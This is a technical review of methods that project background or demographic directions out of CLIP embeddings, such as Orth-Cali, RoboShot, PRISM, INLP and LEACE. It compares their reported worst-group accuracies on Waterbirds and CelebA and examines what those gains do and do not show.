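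A classifier can mislabel a photo because of its background even when it puts more weight on the bird. In an example from Adila and colleagues, w has a weight of 1.2 on the bird and 0.8 on the background. A photo of a landbird over water has a background component of 0.7 but a bird component of only −0.3. The background adds 0.56 to the margin and the bird subtracts 0.36, so the margin is 0.20 and the label is "waterbird". They then remove a slightly inaccurate background direction, nine parts water and one part landbird. The margin falls to −0.28, which corrects the label to "landbird".

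Now suppose w = (0.5, 0) and the background feature is ±3 instead of ±1. The squared distance is 36 between photos of the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, but only 4 between different birds on the same background. K-means with two clusters would therefore split the photos by background. But w·v is zero when v is the background direction, so removing that direction changes no margins.

Removing an inaccurate direction can make the labels worse. With w = (0.5, 0.8) as before, if the estimate of v is (0.6, 0.8), which mixes in some of the bird, removing it leaves weights of (−0.064, 0.048). The weight on the bird is now negative, and all four groups get the wrong label, as the last column of the table shows. A researcher who took the estimate to be purely background might conclude that the classifier never had useful information about birds, when the removal had destroyed it.

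The vector w is 32 degrees away from the background direction. If v tilts towards the bird by less than that, all four groups get the right label after removal. If v tilts slightly more, as (0.6, 0.8) does at 37 degrees, all four get the wrong label.

Lu and colleagues studied the same problem in a model that adds random noise to the features, and they argue that projection is very sensitive to errors in v. The example supports this when both features have added noise with a standard deviation of 1. Worst-group accuracy is 38% before removal and 84% after removing the exact background direction. It drops to 67% if v's bird component is half the size of its background component, and to 8% if v is (0.6, 0.8).

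The two-dimensional example exaggerates the risk of reversing the classifier, because removing one direction leaves only one other. If a third feature also identifies the bird and has a weight of 0.5, removing (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves weights of (−0.064, 0.048, 0.5), and all four groups get the right label. CLIP's vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and information about the bird is probably spread over many of them. Removing a tilted direction would then lose some of that information without reversing the classifier.

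### Similarities between class and attribute prompts

Chuang and colleagues measured how large w·v is in CLIP by taking the cosine similarity between class prompts, such as "This is a picture of a waterbird", and prompts that describe a background or a gender.

| Class prompt | Similarity to attribute prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | land 0.75, water 0.66 | 0.09 towards land |
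| **Waterbird** | land 0.65, water 0.70 | 0.05 towards water |
| **Dark hair** | male 0.83, female 0.78 | 0.05 towards male |
| **Blond hair** | male 0.77, female 0.85 | 0.08 towards female |

All four classes lean in the expected direction. Chuang and colleagues infer from this that the classifiers use these spurious directions to make predictions.

The individual cosines mostly cancel in w·v because w is the difference between two class vectors. The water prompt has a similarity of 0.70 with "waterbird" and 0.66 with "landbird", so its dot product with w is 0.04. The land prompt has similarities of 0.65 and 0.75 with the same two classes, so its dot product with w is −0.10. The dot product of w with the difference between the water and land prompts is therefore 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. The corresponding dot product for hair colour and gender is 0.13.

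Dividing the 0.14 by the length of the difference between the two background vectors gives w·v. If their cosine similarity were 0.8, that length would be 0.63 and w·v would be about 0.22. This estimate is rough because Chuang and colleagues used several prompts for each background and the table gives one figure. Still, it suggests that w has some weight along the text direction from land to water.

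Part of this weight may come from the words "land" and "water" in the class names, and part may reflect the birds themselves. A prompt about the ocean could resemble "waterbird" because ocean captions often mention gulls. In that case, v would tilt towards the core feature, like (0.6, 0.8) in the example.

The cosines also provide no information about v·x, because they compare texts only with other texts. Suppose w·v is 0.22. If photos with water backgrounds score 0.1 higher along v than photos with land backgrounds, v adds 0.022 to the average difference between their margins. If both sets of photos score the same along v, it adds nothing. This can happen because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the space. Levi and Gilboa separated photos from captions perfectly using only two of the 512 coordinates. The direction from "land" to "water" among the texts may therefore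 differ from the direction that separates land and water backgrounds among the photos.

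## How is the direction for a background or a demographic attribute found?

An attribute direction can come from text or from images. Text methods encode prompts that describe the attribute, such as "This is a water background". They need no photographs or labels, but the result depends on the wording. Image methods use the vectors of photographs that show the attribute. They capture how the attribute varies among the vectors that CLIP classifies, but most of them need attribute labels. The two kinds of method can give different directions, partly because CLIP's vector for a prompt about an animal also reflects the places where people photograph that animal.

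### Prompts that describe the attribute

The simplest method, which Chuang and colleagues call Orth-Proj, projects out the span of the text vectors for a list of attribute prompts. For Waterbirds, they wrote four prompts about land (a land background, a forest, a mountain and a wood) and four about water (a water background, an ocean, a beach and a port). For gender in CelebA, they wrote six, including "A photo of a man" and "A photo of a female celebrity". The text vectors are the columns of A in the previous section's formula, P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

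The entries of AᵀA are the dot products between prompts. Its inverse keeps the formula from subtracting the same component twice when two prompts are similar. With eight prompts, P₀ removes up to eight dimensions.

The span includes what the prompts have in common and anything else that CLIP associates with oceans or forests. Some prompts, such as those about a mountain and a port, describe scenes that Waterbirds doesn't contain.

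To get a better estimate, Chuang and colleagues add pairs of prompts that name the same class but different attributes. One pair is "This is a picture of a landbird with land background" and the same sentence with "water background". Subtracting one text vector from the other cancels much of the bird and the sentence, which leaves mostly the background. Their second method, Orth-Cali, looks for a matrix P that stays close to P₀ but maps the two prompts in each pair, zᵢ and zⱼ, to nearly the same vector. It minimises

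‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over the set of pairs S, |S| is the number of pairs, and λ sets how much the pairs matter. The exact solution is

P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse matrix shrinks a vector along the pair differences and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. CelebA has two pairs, one for dark hair and one for blond hair. Suppose that the male and female prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.95 in both pairs, so each difference has a squared length of 0.1, and that the two differences point the same way. Chuang and colleagues set λ to 1,000, so the calibration divides the component along that direction by 1 + 500 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 101, which nearly removes it, as a second projection would.

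Chuang and colleagues apply P* to the texts. Applying it to the images instead could give different labels, because P* is generally not symmetric.

Without the class names in the prompt pairs, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 82.2% to 52.8%. A plausible reason is that CLIP associates blond hair with women, so the difference between a plain "male" prompt and a plain "female" prompt includes some hair colour. Projecting out that difference would then remove part of the core feature. When both prompts state the hair colour, their difference probably contains less of it.

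### Attributes suggested by a language model

Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali both need a person to name the attribute. RoboShot, the method of Adila and colleagues, asks a language model instead: "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" If the answers are s₁ = "water background" and s₂ = "land background", the direction is

v = (g(s₁) − g(s₂)) / ‖g(s₁) − g(s₂)‖,

where g is CLIP's text encoder. Several pairs of answers give several directions, which RoboShot converts into perpendicular ones before removing them from the image vector one at a time. If two of the directions overlapped, removing the second would put back some of the component along the first.

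RoboShot also prompts a language model for the true differences between the classes. For each direction u, such as one from "short beak" to "long beak", it replaces x with x + (u·x)u, which doubles the image's component along u. A label may therefore change because of the beak rather than the background, so testing reliance on the background requires running the removal step alone.

To analyse the effect of imprecision in the suggested directions, Adila and colleagues modelled each direction as the intended concept plus random noise in all the other concepts. Their bound on the unwanted component left after removal grows with the variance of the noise and shrinks with the square of the direction's weight on the intended concept. This model is probably optimistic, because its noise is as likely to tilt a direction away from the bird as towards it, whereas real prompts about water may tilt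 consistently towards waterbirds.

*PRISM* also starts with a language model, which receives the class names and lists attributes that are likely to be spurious. It then writes a scene description for every combination of class and attribute, such as a landbird beside a lake. From the text vectors of these descriptions, PRISM learns a matrix P by gradient descent on a loss with two parts:

- For two descriptions of the same class with different attributes, the loss is 1 minus their cosine similarity. This pulls a landbird in a forest and a landbird beside a lake together.
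- For two descriptions of different classes with the same attribute, the loss is the amount by which their cosine similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. This pushes a landbird beside a lake and a waterbird beside a lake apart.

PRISM calls P a projection, but no step of the algorithm keeps it an orthogonal projection, and the second part of the loss rewards separating the classes further. A label could therefore change because of that separation rather than the removal of background information. PRISM-mini, a version that needs less computation, avoids this problem by putting the text vectors of the suggested attributes into the Orth-Proj formula.

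### Group averages and background photographs

When the photographs are labelled, the most direct choice is the difference between the groups' average vectors, such as the average for photos with water backgrounds minus the average for photos with land backgrounds. Projecting out this direction makes the two averages equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) calls this Mean Projection. In tests on gender in word vectors, this one projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of an iterative method did.

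The result depends on which photographs go into the averages. In the Waterbirds training split, 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the birds on land. If the bird and the background contribute separately to the vector, then

mean(water) − mean(land) = background difference + 0.836 × bird difference,

where 0.836 is 0.852 minus 0.016. The estimated "background" direction therefore includes most of the difference between waterbirds and landbirds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* derives a general version of this split, with one part from differences within each class and another that comes through the class label.

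In the worked example from the previous section, this direction would tilt 40 degrees towards the bird, past the 32 degrees at which removal gives every group the wrong label.

The validation and test splits avoid the problem because each class is divided evenly between the backgrounds, so the bird term is zero. Another solution is to subtract the background means within each class and average the two differences. In the training split, however, one of those means would come from only 56 waterbirds on land. If the photos in that group have an average cosine similarity of 0.8, sampling error would move their mean by about 0.06, enough to tilt a true difference of length 0.3 by 11 degrees.

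VisualDistiller, Dai and Joshi's method, uses photographs of backgrounds with no bird pasted onto them. It applies the Orth-Proj formula to the image vectors of these photographs instead of to prompt vectors.

Some versions use random nature photographs and need no labels. Others use photographs of the same kind of scene as the one behind the bird, or the exact scene the bird was pasted onto. These versions require knowing each image's background, and they apply different projections to different images. For hair colour in CelebA, Dai and Joshi used photographs of bald celebrities, which show a man or a woman but no hair.

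Using background photographs to find the direction avoids the artificial link between birds and backgrounds in the training split. However, removing the photographs' vectors can shift every margin, just as removing the vectors of single prompts can.

### Directions learned by classifiers

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns its directions from labelled vectors:

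1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Project out the classifier's weight vector, so that this classifier no longer works.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

In a test of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and to 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. This suggests that a person choosing prompts is also likely to miss some of the ways CLIP encodes gender.

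One round may not be enough, as a small example shows. Let z be +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and let n be an unrelated property, such as +1 for a bright photo and −1 for a dark one. The first feature is z + n and the second is n. The best classifier for the background has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second feature from the first gives z exactly. Projecting out that direction leaves only the sum of the features, z + 2n, which is still higher on average for water. A second round removes this sum too, but that leaves nothing, so the information about brightness is also lost.

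In this example, the difference between group means points along (1, 0). Projecting it out leaves only n, which contains no information about the background. One projection is enough because it removes the difference in averages, whereas a classifier's weights are also fitted to cancel noise.

R-LACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, trains the classifier and the projection against each other. It solves

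min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(zₙ, θᵀPxₙ),

where ℓ is the loss for predicting the attribute value zₙ of image n. The classifier weights θ make this loss as small as possible, and P makes it as large as possible by removing at most k dimensions. Training alternates between the two. The average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes a direct search difficult, so R-LACE searches over all such averages as well.

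When the classifier is a linear regression and k is 1, the exact solution is to remove the direction of the covariance between the features and the attribute. For an attribute with two values, this is the direction of the difference between the group means. Ravfogel and colleagues used this result to prove that INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary.

### LEACE and linear guardedness

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) gives a formula that needs no training loop. Write μ for the mean image vector, Σ for the covariance matrix of the image vectors, and c for the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. The erased vector is

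r(x) = x − K⁺QK(x − μ).

The terms work from right to left:

- **x − μ** is the image's deviation from the average.
- **K**, the inverse square root of Σ, rescales the deviation so that the data vary equally in every direction and the features are uncorrelated. This is called whitening.
- **Q** is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariance, Kc. It keeps only the part of the whitened deviation that is correlated with the attribute.
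- **K⁺** reverses the whitening.

The formula then subtracts this part from x. If some directions have no variance, K uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores them.

For a two-valued attribute, the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the two group means. Then

r(x) = x − (a·(x − μ))δ, where a = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The vector a has the same direction as the weights of a linear regression that predicts the attribute. LEACE therefore estimates the attribute with something like a probe, but subtracts along the difference in means. In the example with z and n, a is (1, −1) and the direction to subtract is (1, 0). After erasure, both features equal n, so LEACE removes the background and keeps the brightness in both. An orthogonal projection would set the first feature to zero. Whitening may not always help, since Dai and Joshi tried a similar adjustment in VisualDistiller and found no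 significant improvement.

The guarantee is *linear guardedness*: no linear predictor of the attribute does better than the best constant guess. "Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss function, which includes the losses that researchers normally use to train linear probes. *LEACE* proves that this condition is equivalent to each of the following:

- All attribute groups have the same mean vector.
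- Every feature has zero covariance with the attribute.
- Every linear function of the features has the same average in all groups.

LEACE guarantees linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change to the vectors among all maps that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. Mean Projection also guarantees it, but usually changes the vectors more. Both guarantees hold exactly only for the data used to fit the map.

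The last condition applies to the zero-shot margin, which is a linear function of the image vector. After LEACE, photos with land and water backgrounds have the same average margin, whatever the class prompts are. This can be harmful if background and bird type are correlated in the data used to fit LEACE. In the Waterbirds training split, a perfect bird classifier should give photos with water backgrounds a higher average margin, because most of them show waterbirds.

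*Erasing the Wrong Thing* calculates how much erasure distorts the margins when it forces their averages on water and on land to be equal. Suppose that after erasure, waterbirds still have an average margin D higher than landbirds on the same background. For the averages to match, the margin for landbirds on water must be 0.84D lower than for landbirds on land. Waterbirds on water then end up only 0.16D above landbirds on land.

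A variant called TC-LEACE removes the covariance with the attribute within each class. With two classes, this removes up to two directions, and it lets the attribute groups' overall averages differ as much as the class labels imply. Another variant, SPLINCE, preserves the covariance between the features and the class label but still forces the overall averages to be equal. Ravfogel and colleagues use an idea similar to TC-LEACE in a version of INLP that trains each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class. All three methods need class labels as well as attribute labels.

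### Why a subspace rather than single coordinates?

SFID, an earlier method, takes a simpler approach and overwrites the coordinates of the CLIP vector that encode gender. It trains a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) to predict gender, selects the 100 coordinates most useful for this prediction, and replaces each with its average over images for which the forest was unsure.

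In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao and colleagues argue that attributes are spread over many coordinates, so a method should remove directions that combine coordinates. They compared SFID with their own method, which finds its directions with INLP, on FairFace vectors from ViT-B/32. The table gives the accuracy of a new linear probe for the attribute each method was meant to remove.

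| Attribute | Original | 100 coordinates replaced | 1 direction removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender** | 94.7% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 50.0% |
| **Race** | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| **Age** | 60.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

Overwriting a fifth of the 512 coordinates barely affected the probes, but removing ten directions affected them greatly. Because the groups differ in size, always guessing the most common one would beat the figures in the last column, especially for age.

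The selected coordinates also varied between datasets. The top 100 for gender in FairFace and in FACET, another set of photographs of people, had 40 in common, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the attributes share coordinates, because the top 100 for gender included 37 of the top 100 for race and 31 of the top 100 for age. That evidence is weaker because, although both overlaps are above chance, race and age shared only the 20 expected by chance.

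There is a geometric reason to expect this result. Rotating all image and text vectors together would change their coordinates but not their dot products, so CLIP's similarities and loss would stay the same. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect gender to line up with a single coordinate. A typical direction has many small entries, and overwriting some of them leaves the rest unchanged.

The number of directions in the subspace depends on the method. INLP needed more than ten for gender, but removing a single direction, the difference in means, guarantees linear guardedness on the fitting data. With more groups, the number needed is at most one less than the number of groups, so at most six for FairFace's seven race groups and eight for its nine age bands. In a test on a language model with 18 parts of speech, *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still hadn't fully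 erased the information. A large INLP subspace is therefore weak evidence that an attribute occupies that many dimensions.

### Why text and image directions can disagree

Researchers call the separation between CLIP's image and text vectors the *modality gap*. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) reports that matching pairs align locally while the two sets of vectors stay apart globally, and attributes this to the contrastive loss. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) notes that others have attributed the gap to the encoders' random starting weights, but cites experiments that contradict this explanation.

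If the gap were only a constant shift, subtracting one prompt vector from another would cancel it, though it would still affect methods such as Orth-Proj that use whole prompt vectors. But the difference between "land" and "water" in text may also include directions along which photographs hardly vary. If the text-derived direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true background difference among photos, projecting it out would leave that difference at 87% of its original length, since √(1 − 0.5²) is about 0.87. The background could then still affect the labels if the class prompts are sensitive to the part that remains.

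Moving the two sets of vectors closer together doesn't solve this. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that on ten image classification datasets, bringing the average image and text vectors together steadily reduced the gap but eventually lowered accuracy, with some labels receiving a disproportionate share of the predictions. Adding the same vector to all the image vectors or all the text vectors also leaves the direction of the background difference unchanged.

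The prompts may also mix classes with backgrounds. Dai and Joshi measured how similar the prompts "a photo of a camel" and "a photo of a cow" were to photographs of deserts and pastures that contained neither animal. They collected 800 to 1,000 photographs of each kind. The camel prompt was notably similar to the deserts, and the cow prompt to the pastures. The same pattern held for polar bears with glaciers and pandas with bamboo forests, and also when they compared prompts about the places with photographs of the animals. Prompts about dogs showed no such difference between forests and deserts.

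Dai and Joshi conclude that the text vectors contain context that the prompts don't mention. Cosine similarity can't fully establish this, because the association could also come from the image side, if the image encoder gives an empty desert some of the features of a camel. Wherever the association comes from, the class prompt for "camel" favours deserts, which is the kind of reliance the test is meant to detect. But a direction computed from "a photo of desert" may also contain some information about camels, so removing it could weaken the evidence for the class itself.

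Chuang and colleagues warn that "white" or "black" in a prompt may match the colour of the photo instead of a person's race. A direction computed from such prompts would then separate photographic styles as well as people.

Dai and Joshi compared text and image directions on Waterbirds, removing one vector from each image's features according to its known background. With a ViT model, zero-shot worst-group accuracy was 35.7% before removal. Removing the vector of a general prompt about land or water lowered it to 17.5%, but using more specific prompts, which named an ocean, a lake, a forest or a bamboo forest, raised it to 46.6%. Removing the vector of a random photo of land or water raised it to 54.8%. The wording of the prompt therefore made a larger difference than whether the vector came from a specific prompt or a photo.

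## Does removing the background direction change predictions on Waterbirds?

In published tests on Waterbirds, removing background directions from CLIP's vectors changed many predicted labels. Worst-group accuracy usually rose, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points, but it fell with some models. It is hard to tell whether the labels changed because background information was removed, since the same removal can shift every photo's margin towards "waterbird", which also raises accuracy for the group that usually does worst.

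A change in worst-group accuracy sets a minimum on how many predictions changed. If it rises from 35% to 45%, the group that scored 35% now scores at least 45%, so at least 10% of that group's predictions changed. The same reasoning applies to a fall. The largest gain in Dai and Joshi's zero-shot tests, from 36.1% to 75.2%, means at least 39% of the predictions in one group changed. Removing a single random direction would usually change far fewer, because it barely changes the margins.

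### What should happen to each group?

If CLIP relies on the background, a water background raises a photo's margin and a land background lowers it. Removing that influence should raise accuracy in the two conflicting groups and lower it in the two aligned groups.

However, a classifier can also lean towards "landbird" on every background. *PRISM* gives zero-shot accuracies for each group, apparently for CLIP's ResNet-50. The model labelled 99.0% of landbirds on land correctly but only 59.8% of waterbirds on water, although both backgrounds match the bird. If removal happens to correct this lean by raising all margins equally, the groups change differently:

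| Group | Background influence removed | All margins shifted towards "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird on land** | lower accuracy | lower accuracy |
| **Waterbird on land** | higher accuracy | higher accuracy |
| **Landbird on water** | higher accuracy | lower accuracy |
| **Waterbird on water** | lower accuracy | higher accuracy |

The two explanations predict the same changes for photos with land backgrounds, because the margin rises under both. Only results on photos with water backgrounds can distinguish between them. Waterbirds on land are usually the worst group, so a rise in worst-group accuracy fits either explanation.

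These predictions concern average margins. Removing a direction also removes variation along it among photos with the same background. If that variation were unrelated to the bird, accuracy could rise in all four groups.

When Dai and Joshi erased the backgrounds from the photographs, the results for both waterbirds and landbirds on water changed as expected if the model relies on backgrounds. Results for projection are harder to check because most papers report only worst-group and average accuracy.

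### The results from 2023

Chuang and colleagues tested two text-based methods on CLIP's ResNet-50. Worst-group accuracy was 39.6% before removal. It rose to 48.1% with Orth-Proj, which projects out the span of eight background prompts, and to 74.0% with Orth-Cali, which also uses pairs of prompts that name the same bird on different backgrounds.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the pairs. Their wording mattered, since worst-group accuracy was only 57.5% when the prompts left out the bird. The initial projection also helped, since performance on Waterbirds dropped when Chuang and colleagues skipped it. Raising the calibration strength λ from 200 to 1,000 made less difference, increasing worst-group accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0% and lowering the average from 80.8% to 78.7%.

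Average accuracy was 77.3% before removal, 83.6% with Orth-Proj and 78.7% with Orth-Cali. The 6.3-point rise with Orth-Proj could mean that removal changed more than the background's influence, depending on how the average weights the groups. If groups are weighted by their share of the training set, the conflicting groups make up only 5% of the average and could have added at most about 3 points. The aligned groups would then have gained too, which less reliance on the background wouldn't explain. If every test image counts equally, gains in the conflicting groups could explain the whole rise.

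For the larger ViT-L/14, Chuang and colleagues report that Orth-Cali raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 68.8%, while average accuracy barely changed. Their Orth-Proj figures for this model (61.4% worst-group accuracy, 86.4% average accuracy and a gap of 25.0 points) are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for ResNet-50 on CelebA. The CelebA figures appear again in a second table, so the Waterbirds entry is more likely to be the wrong one.

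*PRISM*'s comparison table doesn't settle the matter. For Orth-Proj on ViT-L/14, it lists a worst-group accuracy of 45.3%, which matches Chuang and colleagues' figure before any removal, and an average of 86.4%, which matches their doubtful figure for Orth-Proj.

The closest replication is PRISM-mini, which uses the Orth-Proj formula with attributes suggested by a language model. It raised worst-group accuracy on ViT-L/14 from 36.4% to 69.5%, and average accuracy from 89.3% to 92.6%. On ResNet-50, *PRISM* reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 38.3% to 62.0%, while the average fell from 92.8% to 91.7%. Plain projection can therefore help ViT-L/14 considerably, even if the 61.4% figure is wrong. PRISM-mini's prompts differ from Chuang and colleagues' eight, so its result can't be used to determine the correct value for their test.

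### Do the results hold on other models?

Lu and colleagues reran Orth-Cali and RoboShot, but not Orth-Proj, on several models. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) also reran RoboShot, in *SAGE: Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration for Mitigating Multimodal Bias*. The table gives worst-group accuracies from both papers. ALIGN is a CLIP-like model from Google, and AltCLIP is a version of CLIP with a different text encoder.

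| Model | Lu: no removal | Lu: Orth-Cali | Lu: RoboShot | Ye: no removal | Ye: RoboShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-B/32** | 41.4% | 55.0% | 54.4% | 27.5% | 39.3% |
| **ViT-L/14** | 31.9% | 58.6% | 45.2% | 27.6% | 48.1% |
| **ResNet-50** | 35.4% | 64.8% | 26.6% | 41.0% | 27.6% |
| **ALIGN** | 47.5% | 28.4% | 41.0% | 50.0% | 38.3% |
| **AltCLIP** | – | – | – | 37.2% | 54.2% |

On the two models that Chuang and colleagues tested, Orth-Cali raised worst-group accuracy by roughly as much here as in their results. It gained 27 points on ViT-L/14, compared with their 23, and 29 on ResNet-50, compared with their 34. The accuracies it reached were about ten points lower than theirs on both models. On ALIGN, however, Orth-Cali lowered worst-group accuracy by 19 points.

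The two sets of RoboShot results agree on the direction of the change for every model they share. Accuracy rises for both ViTs and falls for ResNet-50 and ALIGN. The declines are evidence that removal changed predictions, but not that it fixed mistakes. For ResNet-50 to fall from 35.4% to 26.6%, at least 8.8% of the predicted labels in some group must have changed.

RoboShot often reduced average accuracy sharply. In Lu and colleagues' test on ViT-L/14, average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 64.4%, while worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points. In Ye and colleagues' tests, average accuracy fell on all five models, by between 6 and 20 points. These figures don't isolate the effect of removal, because RoboShot also strengthens features that a language model identifies as helpful.

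Lu and colleagues also got poor results on ResNet-50 with their own method, TIE, and offer a different explanation. They suggest that the background direction in the text vectors doesn't match the one in this model's image vectors. But Orth-Cali also takes its directions from text, and its best result was on ResNet-50. Lu and colleagues attribute that result to randomness, since Orth-Cali adjusts the texts without considering the images. Chuang and colleagues found a gain of 34 points on the same model, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

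The wording of the background prompts can matter as much as the method. Lu and colleagues tried two other templates with ViT-B/32, one containing only the name of the background and one beginning "A photo with a spurious feature". Orth-Cali's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 64.1% with the first and 67.1% with the second, while RoboShot's fell from 54.4% to 44.4% and 46.0%. The class prompts stayed the same, so accuracy before removal was always 41.4%.

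With the true background labels, TIE, which shifts the image vectors instead of projecting them, reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.8% on ViT-L/14, 71.4% on ViT-B/32 and 53.0% on ResNet-50. When CLIP predicted the backgrounds instead, these figures fell to 61.6%, 61.2% and 34.1%, and the ResNet-50 result was slightly worse than with no change. When Ye and colleagues reran the version with predicted backgrounds, it reached only 39.1% on ViT-L/14, and on AltCLIP it lowered worst-group accuracy from 37.2% to 21.0%.

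### Do closer background photographs help more?

Dai and Joshi tested VisualDistiller by removing the vectors of photographs that matched the test image's background more and more closely. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Photograph removed | ViT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 35.7% (90.4%) | 36.1% (92.9%) |
| **Any scene from Places** | 42.7% (90.6%) | 48.3% (90.7%) |
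| **Same broad type (land or water)** | 54.8% (87.0%) | 66.8% (86.4%) |
| **Same specific type (such as forest or lake)** | 57.9% (87.5%) | 71.3% (81.7%) |
| **The exact background** | 55.5% (87.6%) | 75.2% (87.7%) |

Removing directions that matched the background more closely generally worked better, although on the ViT the exact background did slightly worse than a similar scene. On the ResNet, image vectors also worked better than text vectors. Removing the direction for a general prompt about land or water lowered the ResNet's worst-group accuracy to 26.6%, and using a more specific prompt raised it to only 44.2%.

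If b is the unit-length vector of an empty background photo, removing b changes the margin of a bird photo x by −(w·b)(b·x), as with any other direction. The first factor, w·b, is the margin CLIP would give the empty scene when classifying it as "waterbird" or "landbird". If an empty forest has a margin of −0.03 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 with a photo of a gull in that forest, removing the forest direction raises the gull's margin by 0.021.

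Matching the photographs to the backgrounds should therefore help most if CLIP gives empty land and water scenes different margins. The gains suggest that it does, which is evidence from image vectors that the class prompts are sensitive to scenery. However, the researchers used each image's known background to choose which vector to remove, rather than removing one direction from every photo.

Some of the gain probably doesn't depend on matching the removed background to the photo. On both models, removing an arbitrary Places scene gave about a third of the improvement that removing the exact background gave. If CLIP is biased towards "landbird" for photographs in general, an arbitrary scene would also have a negative margin, and removing it would raise the margins of most bird photos.

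Dai and Joshi's results for trained probes fit this explanation. Training adjusts a probe's cut-off to the data, so there should be less of a general lean to correct. Removing an arbitrary scene lowered the probes' worst-group accuracy from 72.3% to 70.1% on the ViT and raised it from 61.4% to 61.8% on the ResNet. Removing the exact background raised it to 88.2% and 79.3%, respectively. These probes learned from the skewed training split, so we can't infer from their reliance on backgrounds how much the zero-shot classifier relies on backgrounds.

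A version that needs no background labels projects the features of the same set of random nature photographs out of every image's features. With 20 photographs, it raised the ViT probe's worst-group accuracy from 72.3% to 82.4%, but the ResNet probe's only from 61.4% to 62.8%.

### Larger gains in 2025 and 2026

The full PRISM method, which learns a matrix from scene descriptions, reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.2% on ViT-L/14 and 70.2% on ResNet-50. Average accuracy rose from 89.3% to 93.6% on ViT-L/14 and fell from 92.8% to 91.9% on ResNet-50.

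*PRISM* states that the method improved every group. The published ResNet-50 results confirm this for one informative group, waterbirds on water, which started at 59.8%. The worst group scored 62.0% after PRISM-mini and 70.2% after the full method, so waterbirds on water must have scored at least that high in each case. If the model relied on the background, this group should have done worse without its helpful background.

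The size of the gain also suggests another cause. The lowest accuracy before removal, 38.3%, was probably for waterbirds on land. If removal only made the two backgrounds equivalent, accuracy for waterbirds on either background should end up between 38.3% and 59.8%, but PRISM-mini raised it above that range.

PRISM-mini removes whole prompt vectors without centring, so a shift of all margins towards "waterbird" is a plausible explanation. The full method also trains its matrix to push the two classes apart, which could help every group. The group figures warrant caution because they average 83.5% over the test images, or 89.2% with training weights, and neither matches the 92.8% that *PRISM* lists beside them.

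In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao and colleagues used images instead of prompts to find orthogonal directions, which they rotated so that each photo had large components along only a few. They named each direction by looking at the photos and text descriptions with the largest components along it. Removing the directions that described backgrounds increased worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. The search used no class prompts, so the word "waterbird" can't have influenced these directions. A direction named after forests could still contain some information about the birds that appear in them.

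Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, report 83.3% on ViT-L/14 and 75.1% on both ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50. Their method compares each test photo with 56 training photos from each of the four groups instead of removing a direction. It lowers the photo's score for a group if the photo lies in a sparse region relative to that group's examples. The training split has only 56 waterbirds on land, so the method uses all of them. The examples are grouped by bird as well as by background, so the gains may come from better information about birds, which makes them weak evidence of reliance on the background.

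In the same paper, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report a more relevant measurement, the distance from the prompt "a photo of a waterbird" to the centre of each group of images, relative to the group's spread. For ViT-L/14, the prompt was closer to landbirds on water than to waterbirds on land. An association between "waterbird" and water would explain that order, but a general lean towards "landbird" would not.

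### Why do the starting accuracies differ?

Chuang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 45.3% for ViT-L/14 before any removal, while *PRISM* reports 36.4%, Lu and colleagues report 31.9%, and Ye and colleagues report 27.6%. All four used the same photographs, so the differences must come from how each team ran the model.

Prompts alone can produce differences this large. Chuang and colleagues used "This is a picture of a waterbird", while Lu and colleagues used "a photo of a waterbird". Ye and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a template for ViT-L/14. Averaging 80 templates gave 33.3%, and picking one at random gave 39.6% on average over three runs. For each photo, their method, SAGE, picks the template that most separates the two class scores, and it reached 47.8%. SAGE removes nothing from the vectors, yet its score almost matches RoboShot's in their tests. A gain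 of 20 points therefore doesn't by itself show that a method has removed the background's influence.

By changing w, a template can alter both how strongly the classifier responds to scenery and how far it leans towards "landbird" overall.

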